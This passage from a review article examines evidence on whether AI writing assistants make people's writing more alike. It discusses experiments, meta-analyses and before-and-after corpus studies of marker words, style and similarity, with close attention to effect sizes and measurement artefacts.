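Researchers can also directly vary how much help writers get from a model. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, randomly divided 24 students into three groups of eight. One group had no model, another could send a model up to three prompts, and the third had unlimited access. All 24 wrote about whether colleges should encourage students to follow their interests rather than choose courses likely to lead to jobs.

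The average cosine similarity between an essay and the model's replies to its writer was 0.444 with limited access and 0.552 with unlimited access. The difference was in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.21), and with eight people in each group, only a very large effect was likely to reach significance. The limited version of the chatbot also gave shorter replies and was instructed to offer only general guidance, so even a larger sample with the same design could not show whether a difference came from the amount of help or the kind of help.

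Christenson and colleagues measured only similarity to the suggestion, so their results can't show whether unlimited access made students' essays more like one another. Unlike Welzel and Vincent, they also had no baseline score from unaided essays.

Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. The groups are too small to establish a difference, but a larger trial could test for one.

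### Editing a draft for personal style

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can edit a model's draft to sound like themselves. The 81 participants each chose six writing tasks where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apologies, and listed the details to include in each text. For some tasks, they then received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini and edited it for at least two minutes. For the others, they wrote the text alone.

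The researchers compared the texts with a style embedding. They report Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.

| Comparison | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|
| Edited drafts are closer to the writer's unaided style than the original drafts were | 0.55 |
| Edited drafts are more alike than unaided texts | 1.42 |
| Edited drafts are less alike than the original drafts | 0.69 |
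| Edited drafts are closer to other people's edited drafts than to the writer's own unaided texts | 1.14 |

Editing the model's text restored some of each person's style, moving the text closer to that person's unaided writing than to other people's. But the edited texts kept enough of the model's style that one person's edited wedding vows would typically resemble a stranger's edited text more than anything the same person had written alone.

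On average, participants rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written themselves. They may care about features that the embedding doesn't measure, or they may have stopped noticing the model's habits after working on the draft.

An effect size of 1.42 is large, but two design choices may have increased it. Baumler and colleagues picked the embedding model that was best at telling participants' unaided texts apart, which would tend to make those texts look varied. The unaided texts also only had to be 150 characters long, while the drafts began at about 150 words, so the difference in length could have contributed. The result applies only to style. Participants supplied the details for every draft, and the study did not test whether their ideas converged.

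The starting point probably matters too. Everyone in this experiment began the assisted tasks with a complete draft by the model, whereas the students in Christenson and colleagues' study mostly began writing before they asked for help.

### An experiment that found more variety

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) found that exposure to a model's ideas could increase variety. More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries read example answers, then thought of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. Some saw only ideas from earlier participants, while others saw a few or many ChatGPT ideas mixed in. Each new answer could become an example for later participants in the same condition.

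Groups who saw many ChatGPT ideas produced more varied ideas than groups who saw only human ones, and their variety grew faster. Seeing only a few ChatGPT ideas made no clear difference, and neither did telling people which ideas came from AI. People's individual ideas were no more creative after seeing ChatGPT ideas.

This result conflicts less with the other experiments than it appears to, because Ashkinaze and colleagues used a different baseline. People in their comparison group read one another's ideas rather than working unaided, and this can also make people converge. For example, residents who read three neighbours' letters before writing to the city may repeat the same points. ChatGPT's ideas may have added variety because they came from outside the group.

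The participants read ChatGPT's ideas and submitted one short idea of their own for each object. They did not ask ChatGPT for help or write with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how AI-generated ideas affect people who come across them, but weak evidence about the effect of a writing assistant.

### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis puts the results of many studies on a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Two meta-analyses have estimated whether help from generative AI makes people's creative work more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found a large loss of diversity. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) found a small increase in similarity, and its conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports the size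 of that increase.

| | Holzner and colleagues | De Rooij and Biskjaer |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of this question | 4 | 19 |
| Effect sizes | 6 | 61 |
| Average effect | g = −0.863 | d = 0.334 |
| Meaning of a positive number | More diverse | More alike |

The signs differ only because one measures diversity and the other similarity. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so Holzner and colleagues' estimate is large and de Rooij and Biskjaer's is fairly small.

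#### Why the estimates differ

Holzner and colleagues had much less evidence on diversity. They searched until May 2025 for titles containing a word such as "creative" or "idea", so they could not have found *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*. They used Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment to compare the creativity of people and AI, but left its finding of greater diversity out of their average for diversity. One of their four diversity studies, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compares people's stories with stories by 60 models, so it does not test whether a model's help makes people's stories more alike.

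The results included in the meta-analysis varied widely. Its I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 93.7%. The 95% interval for the average effect was −1.33 to −0.40. A standard calculation from the same figures gives a wider range, about −2.5 to 0.8, for the true effect in a new study, which could therefore be anything from a very large loss of diversity to a gain. Removing the most extreme result shrank the average effect to −0.656, which is still a loss.

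De Rooij and Biskjaer had many more results, often several from the same study. Results from the same study are not independent, because they may come from the same participants or texts. The researchers therefore used a three-level model, which separates variation within a study from variation between studies, so that a study with ten results does not count as ten studies. Their estimate changed little when they varied the analysis, and they found no sign that it came from journals' preference for positive results.

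They also found a stronger effect when people had to generate ideas within a narrow subject than when the task had few constraints. This compares averages for groups of studies, so other differences between the studies, such as the model or the kind of help, could explain part of the result. Incentives, which Jo and Raghavan deliberately varied in their experiments, might matter too.

De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate is the better guide to the average effect because it includes more studies and treats related results better. Neither average is a good prediction of the effect for a particular class, assistant or assignment.

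#### What "small" means

An effect size of 0.334 means the average rose by about a third of the typical spread in scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen score from the assisted group is higher than one from the unaided group is about 59%, compared with 50% if there were no effect and 73% for an effect size of 0.863.

However, the effect size depends on which scores the researchers use to calculate the standard deviation. The four invented Market Street replies from Ana, Ben, Dev and Ella had an average similarity of 0.70. The similarities of the six pairs have a standard deviation of 0.111, but the four replies' own scores have a standard deviation of only 0.068, because each is an average over three pairs. If a model raised every similarity by 0.05, the effect size would be 0.45 calculated from pairs and 0.74 calculated from replies. The same change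 would look small to medium in one paper and nearly large in another. In a bigger group, each reply's score averages over more pairs, so the gap can be wider.

The measure of similarity can also change the result. According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, many of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer combined used text embeddings, while others asked experts to rate the variety of meanings. Effect sizes can vary widely even with one kind of measure. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) used cosine similarity to compare models' ideas with people's in five datasets. The models' ideas were less diverse in all five, but the effect size ranged from 0.380 to 5.538. These comparisons concern models' own ideas rather than assisted writing, but they show that an effect size can be hard to interpret without knowing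 the study's design.

A small effect size also doesn't settle whether the convergence matters. De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that an effect too subtle to notice in one person's work can have large consequences when many people use similar systems. That is possible, particularly if people learn from one another's AI-assisted texts. But wider use of the same tool doesn't increase its effect on each pair of texts. If 30% of writers use a model, and only the 9% of pairs in which both writers use it become more alike, an effect of 0.334 among users would raise average similarity across the whole population by only about 0.03 of the spread between pairs.

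## What changed in writing outside the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can decide who may use a model. Outside the laboratory, they often know little about who used one, so many studies compare texts from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. These studies provide strong evidence that the vocabulary of published writing has changed, but much weaker evidence that writers' texts have become more alike.

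The evidence differs in strength partly because the studies measure different things. Some researchers measure how much texts differ from one another, which comes closest to homogenisation. Others measure the variety of words within each text, or count words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve". Variety within each text can increase even as texts become more alike. Suppose people used to write repetitive letters, each with its own small vocabulary. If they now all draw on the same large vocabulary, each letter has more variety, but the letters also have more words in common.

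### A narrower spread of complexity

In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sourati and colleagues measured differences between texts. Their three studies cover more than 880,000 texts. For the before-and-after comparison, they collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. These texts date from January 2018 to November 2024, except for the news articles, which end in November 2023.

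The researchers scored each text on five features of complexity. Four are features of vocabulary, such as the share of words that occur only once, and the fifth is the distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated the variance of each feature across texts and averaged the five variances. A low variance means only that the texts are about equally complex.

They then fitted this model to the monthly figures:

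variance = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × (1 after the release, 0 before) + b₃ × time since the release + error.

Here b₁ is the existing trend, b₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. Asterisks mark significant results.

| Texts | Existing trend, b₁ | Sudden jump, b₂ | Change in trend, b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | −0.0008* | −0.0427 | −0.0014* |
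| Local news | 0.0003* | −1.4054* | −0.0022* |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 | 0.4161 | −0.0021* |

The trend in variety shifted downwards in all three collections, although the shift was only just significant for news (p = 0.049). Abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT, and their variety then declined almost three times as fast. Variety dropped suddenly only in the news articles, and that drop is hard to attribute to ChatGPT because few reporters can have been using it from the first month.

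Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written improved predictions of later variance based on past variance alone. This is a Granger causality test, which, despite its name, can establish only prediction. The share improved predictions for abstracts (p = 0.036) and Reddit stories (p = 0.002), but not significantly for news (p = 0.114). The Reddit result should be treated with caution because the test used the previous 20 months of both series, and so estimated 41 coefficients from 62 months of data.

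Text length is another possible explanation, because several of the vocabulary scores depend on it. If the texts became more similar in length, the variance could fall without any change in style.

#### The rewriting experiment

In a separate experiment that avoids the problem of dates, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They gave the models neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar.

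For those two instructions, variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. The reported reductions range from 21% to 50%, although one works out at about 18%. The largest fall, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, came when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories. But when the same model corrected the grammar of abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. The effect is therefore common but not universal, even though, as in Inoshita and colleagues' rewriting study, nobody could reject a change.

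The rewriting also made authors' traits harder to infer from their texts. Using other collections, the researchers trained classifiers to predict these traits and scored them with F1, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses. For the political party of members of Congress, the score fell from 0.664 on original speeches to 0.591 on rewritten ones, compared with 0.490 for random guessing. The errors were also skewed; for example, the classifiers labelled Republicans as Democrats more often than they had on the original speeches.

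Sourati and colleagues trace this loss to weaker links between traits and particular words, but some of the changes are tiny. The correlation between valuing loyalty and using words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the link had disappeared.

### More varied words within each text

Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, compared online news from 2018 and 2024 and found no sign of homogenisation, which they defined as a fall in the variety of words within texts. Two of their three measures barely changed, and the third showed more variety. Words typical of language models had become more common.

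Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found a similar result over a much longer period. They analysed 14,262 papers from all 44 proceedings of CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. A measure of vocabulary variety that adjusts for text length rose by 18.9% from 2021–2023 to 2024–2026. Sentence length within papers varied as much as before.

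Kosch and colleagues see this as contradicting the claim that language models reduce linguistic diversity, for which they cite Sourati and colleagues' study. But the two results are compatible. In Sourati and colleagues' data, the complexity features rose on average after ChatGPT's release while the differences between texts shrank. CHI papers could likewise have gained a richer vocabulary on average while becoming more alike. Neither the news study nor the CHI vocabulary result tests that possibility.

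### Phrases shared between papers

Kosch and colleagues tested for homogenisation with another measure. They drew 25 papers at random from each year, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and calculated the share of distinct four-word phrases that occurred in at least two papers. They repeated the draw 60 times and averaged the results.

| Conference year | Four-word phrases in at least two papers |
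|---|---|
| 2009–2020, average | 0.39% |
| 2021 | 0.42% |
| 2022 | 0.44% |
| 2023 | 0.43% |
| 2024 | 0.43% |
| 2025 | 0.45% |
| 2026 | 0.39% |

The value for every year from 2021 to 2025 was above 0.41%, the highest in the previous period. Removing phrases about artificial intelligence left the rise intact, so a shared interest in AI doesn't explain it. ChatGPT doesn't explain the start of the rise either, because authors submitted papers for the 2021 conference in September 2020, and the 2024 conference was the first whose authors could have used it widely. Someone who compared only 2020 with 2025 might easily have credited the rise to ChatGPT.

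The fall in 2026 doesn't show that papers stopped converging. It comes from a single year, and the measure counts a phrase once whether two papers or all 25 contain it, so the score wouldn't rise if the phrase spread to more papers. The comparison also covers only the first 2,000 words, less than a fifth of a typical 2026 paper, which leaves out most of the methods and results.

#### The permission notice

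An earlier version of the analysis showed shared phrasing falling over the last three conferences because the software had treated the publisher's first-page copyright and permission notice as part of the article. Of the 25 papers drawn for 2020, 20 contained phrases from the notice, whereas only 6% of the 2019 papers carried it.

Kosch and colleagues removed 1.09% of all words as publishers' text, and most of that was the notice. Even this small share can dominate a count of shared phrases, because the notice is identical wherever it appears and two independent papers share few four-word phrases. The amount also varied from year to year, which created a trend. Student essays have similar boilerplate, such as cover sheets and honour statements. A college that introduced a standard AI declaration after 2022 could make its students' essays look more alike.

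Keeping the total number of words constant introduced a second artefact. Recent papers are longer, so only 9 fitted within the total, compared with 31 from the early years. With fewer papers to compare, fewer phrases recurred, which again produced a false decline.

### Similarity across the web and in journals

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly archived web pages each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and measured how similar the longest paragraphs from each page were. By mid-2025, a detector classed about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pages were more similar in meaning in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004). The correlation between AI text and similarity in style was 0.24 and not significant, although 83% of Americans in an accompanying survey agreed that distinctive writing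 styles were disappearing.

The average cosine similarity between AI pages was 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 between the other pages. Both figures are close to zero because random pages usually concern unrelated subjects. The difference may arise because AI pages cover a narrower range of subjects. If so, people's writing about any one subject could be as varied as before.

The effect on the whole web should also be small. If only pairs of AI pages are more alike than other pairs, AI text on 35% of pages would raise average similarity by about 0.002. Anything else that gradually narrowed the subjects of new pages over those years could produce a similar correlation.

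*AI与人*, an article by 刘 (2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, draws on Nature's *Bland new world* (2026) to describe a much-reported study of more than 400,000 papers in Web of Science, a database of journal articles. After ChatGPT's release, authors published more papers each, and the papers became more alike in content and style. This result concerns similarity between texts, but the article omits the study's name, how similarity was measured and the size of the increase. Without those details, the result is weak evidence. For example, if authors began to publish several papers on the same project, the papers would look more alike even if different authors' work did not.

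### Marker words

The evidence is much stronger for marker words, which language models use unusually often. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) studied 1.84 million articles from 256 engineering journals. Cokyasar fitted the trend in the use of 31 marker words, including "underscore", "intricate" and "pivotal", from January 2015 to November 2022, and then extended it forward. The fit allowed for seasonal patterns and the pandemic.

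From March 2023 to December 2025, the marker words appeared in abstracts 82% more often than the trend predicted. Four control words from the same formal register, such as "moreover", fell 16% below their trend, so the cause was probably not a general move towards formal prose. When Cokyasar tested false release dates in November 2018, 2019 and 2020, the departures from trend were only 4% to 7%. The marker words also became roughly twice as common in the main text of a sample of full articles.

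About 8.5% of the articles in the monthly analysis had only a year of publication, which the database recorded as 1 January. Cokyasar left them out of the monthly figures because including them would have raised marker-word frequency by 5% every January.

Even a large increase in marker words may barely affect how similar texts are. In the abstracts Cokyasar studied, marker words made up 55.4 of every 10,000 words in 2025, compared with a predicted 27.0. An average abstract has about 190 words, so this is roughly one marker word per abstract instead of one in every two abstracts. The variety of words within abstracts rose 4.3% above its trend, and it also rose at CHI. Cokyasar did not measure how similar the abstracts were to one another.

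Marker words are also a poor measure of how much text is AI-written. For the Pew Research Center analysis *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on about 490,000 English web pages collected since 2021. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, and among those published after ChatGPT's release, the share was more than a third. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which gives a rough idea of its false positive rate.

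In newly published pages, words typical of AI rose from 11.9 per 10,000 in early 2023 to 21.4 later that year, then more slowly to 26.0 by the first half of 2026. During that slower rise, the share of all .com pages that the detector flagged more than tripled, from 2.8% to 9.4%. Em dashes, another supposed sign of AI, did not become clearly more common until 2025. Researchers would therefore date the spread of AI text quite differently depending on which sign they used.

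### Student writing

Students' work has changed in similar ways. Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, analysed 56,878 essays from a free online course on AI ethics, comparing those written before ChatGPT's release with those written at least a year after it. Average length, counting both words and punctuation marks, rose from about 150 to 230, with a sharp jump around March 2023. Use of "crucial" rose more than sevenfold and "delve" more than tenfold, though "delve" had been so rare that even after this increase only about one essay in 150 would have contained it.

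The share of different words within each essay fell from 0.617 to 0.577. Leppänen and colleagues conclude that vocabulary became less varied, but the essays also got longer, which could explain the drop. The researchers did not compare the essays with one another. The broad themes did not necessarily change, although students mentioned chatbots and language models more often.

Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, controlled the task better. The 1,619 student reports came from one university course between 2021 and 2025, and students chose from the same four datasets and task prompts throughout. The researchers compared the reports with text by four language models and with articles that experts published before ChatGPT's release. After the release, students' style moved closer to the models' style, particularly in the first and last fifths of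 their reports, roughly the introduction and conclusion.

The reports also moved closer to the experts' style. The two results are connected because the models had produced their text by continuing published academic articles, so students who learned to write more like academics would probably have moved towards both. If every student's style shifted by the same amount in the same direction, the reports would all get closer to the models' text but no closer to one another. The study measures similarity to a general model style, not similarity between writers or similarity to a suggestion that a student saw.

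### Fading traces of a first language

Writers' first languages often leave traces in their English. Japanese has no articles, for example, and in older research abstracts Japanese authors tended to use "a" and "the" less often than Europeans did. If those traces fade, authors from different countries are writing more alike in at least one respect.

Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two models to predict which of eight language groups an author belonged to, with American and British English counted separately. They tested the models on 1,200 abstracts from computational linguistics, divided equally among three periods. The better model was right 72.8% of the time for papers published up to 2015 and 63.3% of the time for papers from 2023 to 2025. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

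Most of the decline came before ChatGPT. Accuracy fell significantly between the first period and 2016–2022, when machine translation had improved greatly, but not between 2016–2022 and the last period. With only 400 abstracts per period, a further drop of a few percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Traces of Japanese and Korean faded, but those of Chinese and French did not follow the general decline.

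Part of the fall may come from the test itself. The models had learned from papers written between 1999 and 2021, so newer papers may have been harder because their style was unfamiliar. Utami and Sasano reply that accuracy had already fallen in 2016–2022, which overlaps with the training period. They also had language models rewrite the abstracts, and this reduced accuracy more than the passage of time had. As in Sourati and colleagues' experiment, rewriting can remove signs of who the author is, but this result doesn't establish how much of the historical change came from rewriting.

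### What else changed after 2022

None of these before-and-after comparisons includes a reliable record of who used a model. A rise in marker words could mean that a few authors now let a model write everything or that many accept an occasional phrase. Authors' disclosures don't resolve this ambiguity. Cokyasar found that 3.7% of engineering articles in 2025 disclosed using AI to help with the writing. Of the 98 articles with such a statement in the whole sample, 79 came from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration.

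Comparing users of language models with non-users would help if researchers could tell them apart. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) found that researchers who adopted GPT moved towards its style after ChatGPT's release, while the others' writing stayed more stable. But if a study identifies users by the style of their texts, this result is partly circular, because the study would count people whose style hadn't changed as non-users.

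The writers and their subjects also change. The CHI conference published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026, so many of the authors were probably new. Its subject matter shifted towards AI, and in 2021 it replaced page limits with a word limit. Kosch and colleagues could partly rule out the change of subject as an explanation. A classifier that used only words such as "of" and "across" could tell papers from before and after 2024 apart fairly well, but it did much worse when they split an earlier period at 2014. This suggests a real change of style, though it could have come from new authors. The study did not follow the same authors over time, which would have been a better test.

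The mix of publishers in Cokyasar's data also changed, with one large open-access publisher's share of articles falling from 29.0% to 19.4% in three years. Giving each journal a fixed weight reduced the rise in marker words only from 82% to 72%, so the changing mix explains little of the rise. Most studies of similarity do not check for changes of this kind.

#### Words that go out of fashion

Marker words can also become less common while people continue to use models. At CHI, "delve" rose from 0.07 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. In engineering abstracts, marker words as a group peaked in June 2025 and had fallen by about an eighth by December. Colando and colleagues describe a study of 4,820 psychology reports by British undergraduates, in which the use of eight marker words rose sharply between 2023 and 2024. It declined in 2025, possibly because students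 were hiding their use of AI.

Kosch and colleagues think it more likely that newer models stopped producing the best-known words than that authors deleted them. They note that "underscore" kept rising at CHI while "delve" fell sharply, which would be odd if authors were deleting every word known as a sign of AI. Cokyasar's data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a fall in "delve" is poor evidence that people rely on models less. For example, a student can delete the word from a chatbot's paragraph and keep its argument.

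People can also pick up a model's vocabulary without using the model. Kosch and colleagues cite research that found the same words becoming more common in unscripted academic conversation on podcasts after ChatGPT's release. Someone who learned "delve" from colleagues could use it in an essay written without a model.

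## When reliance and similarity come apart

If similarity between texts is a sign of reliance, the two should rise and fall together. Few studies have measured both in the same writers. The best evidence that they do comes from Jo and Raghavan, who saved every message between participants and a chatbot so they could trace how much of each finished text came from the chatbot.

### Two trials in which they moved together

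Jo and Raghavan preregistered both of their trials. In one, 200 people wrote a short story. In the other, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera, using a short list of its features. Half of the participants in each trial could use a chatbot and had to send it at least one request. The researchers also told a randomly chosen half of the participants that bonuses would go to the most original entries, and told the other half that everyone who met a standard of technical quality would earn one.

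Access to the chatbot made the finished texts significantly more alike in 19 of 28 comparisons across seven embedding models, two tasks and two rewards. Jo and Raghavan split the chatbot users in each reward group at the median adoption score, which is the share of word sequences traced to the chatbot. The table shows, for each half, under how many of the seven embedding models its texts were significantly more alike than those of unaided writers with the same reward.

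| Task and reward | Lower adopters | Higher adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Story, rewarded for originality | 0 | 4 |
| Story, rewarded for technical quality | 1 | 6 |
| Pitch, rewarded for originality | 0 | 6 |
| Pitch, rewarded for technical quality | 5 | 6 |

The people who took more from the chatbot wrote more like one another, and in three of the four rows the lower adopters were hard to distinguish from people without AI. The likely reason for the exception is that the median adoption score among people who wrote pitches for technical quality was 0.87, so a "lower adopter" could have taken most of the pitch from the chatbot.

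The lower adopters' results are less clear than the zeros suggest, because each half of a story group had only about 25 people. For stories rewarded for technical quality, similarity measured with one general-purpose embedding model rose by 0.059 for lower adopters and 0.065 for higher adopters. Measured with a model designed to capture style, it rose by 0.017 for lower adopters and 0.112 for higher adopters. Lower adopters may have kept their own style while their content converged nearly as much as that of higher adopters.

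Lower adopters in the story trial still used the chatbot. They sent it almost three requests on average and spent about three minutes writing them. Some said they had used it for inspiration or to assess their paragraphs, and the adoption score would largely miss these uses.

#### What the reward changed

People chose how much of the chatbot's text to keep, so the table can't show that adoption caused the similarity. In the story trial, participants who kept more of the text reported more experience of writing with AI (1.84 compared with 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4). One participant who objected to using AI was a novelist, who might have written a more distinctive story than the others with or without a chatbot.

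Everyone in the story trial wrote an outline before the chatbot became available, so the researchers could have partly checked whether the people who later adopted more had already planned more similar stories. But they compared outlines only across the four randomly assigned groups, which were about equally varied.

The reward is better evidence because the researchers assigned it. In the pitch trial, rewarding originality lowered the median adoption score from 0.87 to 0.67. It also made chatbot users' pitches significantly more varied when measured with six of the seven embedding models. In the story trial, most of the differences were in the same direction, but none was significant at the 5% level.

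Median adoption fell by less than a quarter when originality, rather than technical quality, earned the reward. The chatbot's effect on the similarity of pitches fell by about three quarters, from 0.117 to 0.030, as measured with the general-purpose embedding model. On one measure of style, the effect was almost as large when the reward was for originality (0.186) as when it was for technical quality (0.202).

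The chatbot's first drafts were about equally similar under both rewards, so most of the difference in similarity arose as people revised. Jo and Raghavan attribute much of it to people's own edits, because those rewarded for originality put little extra effort into their requests. Two people can keep the same amount of a chatbot's text and still differ in how much they change its angle or main selling point.

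### A trial in which AI text rose and similarity did not

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a large rise in AI-generated text with almost no change in similarity. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. All received an introductory reading and could search the web. A randomly chosen half could also use generative AI, and about two thirds of that half used the ChatGPT account provided.

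An AI-text detector flagged 6.6% of the text written by students who were not allowed to use AI. Access to AI raised this share by 22.2 percentage points. The average cosine similarity between essays on the same question was 0.788 without AI, and access changed it by only 0.003.

The ordinary 95% interval for that change runs from about −0.01 to 0.02. The jackknife correction for scores that depend on one another would roughly double the interval's width, so that it runs from about −0.03 to 0.03. With an embedding model from the same family, Jo and Raghavan found rises of 0.020 to 0.098, depending on the task and reward. An effect at the upper end of that range is therefore unlikely in the student essays, but one at the lower end is possible.

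#### Did the essays really not converge?

Contractor and Reyes suggest that their essay questions were open-ended, so the AI had less chance to make students' essays alike. At least one of the questions was not very open-ended. It asked students to analyse three named barriers to the spread of carbon capture: technical limits, cost and policy. Every student who followed the instructions would discuss the same three barriers.

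The shared reading left even less room for the essays to converge. Essays by students without AI had an average cosine similarity of 0.814 to the reading, higher than their similarity to one another. A chatbot that explained the same material may therefore have been able to make the essays only slightly more alike.

Another possibility is that too few students let ChatGPT write for them to affect the group's average. A research assistant read the conversation logs and found that 46 students had used it only for help such as explanations or feedback, seven had only had it do the work for them, and 20 had done both. The 27 students who had it do the work made up about a quarter of those allowed to use AI, so only about 6% of pairs in that group would consist of two such students. If the essays in those pairs were 0.10 more alike than those in other pairs, the group's average similarity would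 rise by only about 0.006, which this experiment could not have distinguished from zero. Comparing the 27 students' essays with one another would be a more sensitive test, although there would be only a few such essays on some questions.

The measure was also fairly blunt. As a check on their embedding model, Contractor and Reyes compared three kinds of pairs:

| Pairs of essays | Average cosine similarity |
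|---|---|
| Same question | 0.79 |
| Same subject, different question | 0.72 |
| Different subjects | 0.16 |

The measure easily detects a change of subject, but answering a different question about the same subject lowers the score by only 0.07. Two students who answer the same question with different arguments would probably differ by less. The researchers did not compare key points or use a style embedding, either of which might have shown convergence that the overall score missed. They found little change in average length, readability and variety of vocabulary, but those averages could stay the same while the essays grew more alike.

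The result is therefore good evidence that access to AI did not make the essays much more alike overall, but weak evidence that the students who delegated their writing produced varied essays. Under either explanation, someone who saw only the similarity scores would have no reason to suspect that only one group had used ChatGPT.

#### More AI text, but also more learning

Students with access to AI also learned more on average. On a test taken without AI immediately after the essay, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. On a second test without AI about a week later, they scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.068).

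Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students who had been allowed AI for the essay were more likely to break the rules by using outside help on the test. Excluding everyone who admitted this reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody reported breaking the rules in the later test, and the proctors saw no violations.

Students used ChatGPT in very different ways, which the average does not show. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between each kind of user and students who were not allowed to use AI. Asterisks mark significant differences.

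| Use of ChatGPT | Text flagged as AI | Essay rating, with AI | Essay rating, a week later without AI | Test, same day | Test, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help only (46 students) | 21.3% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34* | +0.24 |
| Both (20 students) | 57.3% | +0.89* | +0.25 | +0.58* | +0.28 |
| Did the work for them (7 students) | 85.7% | +1.50* | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

The seven students who delegated the work submitted the most highly rated essays, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. One would expect this pattern if students relied too much on ChatGPT for a task meant to teach them something. However, there were only seven of them, and they had chosen to use ChatGPT in this way.

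Randomised experiments avoid that problem. Contractor and Reyes identified six that encouraged some people to use an AI tool to learn rather than to get answers, for example by having it withhold solutions. In four of them, those people scored higher on later tests, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations.

The students who both asked for help and had ChatGPT write for them had the largest gain in the same-day test, even though the detector flagged more than half of their text. Even an accurate measure of how much a model wrote would therefore be a poor guide to whether using it had harmed a student's learning.

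These results apply to a fixed period of study. Everyone had the same 35 minutes and little else to do, so students who saved time on writing could spend it reading. At home, they might finish sooner instead. Contractor and Reyes likewise caution against concluding that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

### Similarity after the model is gone

Similarity might also outlast the use of a model. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied 61 students over a week. Each day, the students listed creative uses for an everyday object and proposed new features for a product. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. Nobody could use it on the first or last day, or in a follow-up about a month after the experiment ended, which they call day 30.

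These are the average cosine similarities for the lists of uses:

| Day | Never had ChatGPT | Had ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Most of the extra similarity disappeared as soon as the students lost access to the chatbot, but some remained. Liu and colleagues concluded that the students' creativity had returned to normal while their ideas stayed more uniform. If so, a chatbot could still shape a person's ideas weeks after they stopped using it.

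The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The difference doubled between day 7 and day 30, although a lingering influence would be expected to fade. The object changed from day to day, and the similarity of the unaided group's answers varied with it, from 0.30 to 0.48. The follow-up used only one object, a sponge, so the choice of object may have affected the result.

Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 or less for the day 30 difference. This probably overstates the certainty, because the groups had only about 30 people each and pairs of ideas are not independent.

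Their other measures gave conflicting results for day 7. The former ChatGPT users' lists still shared more strings of characters than the other group's, but when the researchers plotted the ideas on a two-dimensional map, the two groups' ideas covered equal areas. On day 30, the former users' ideas covered a smaller area.

#### Attempts to find the effect again

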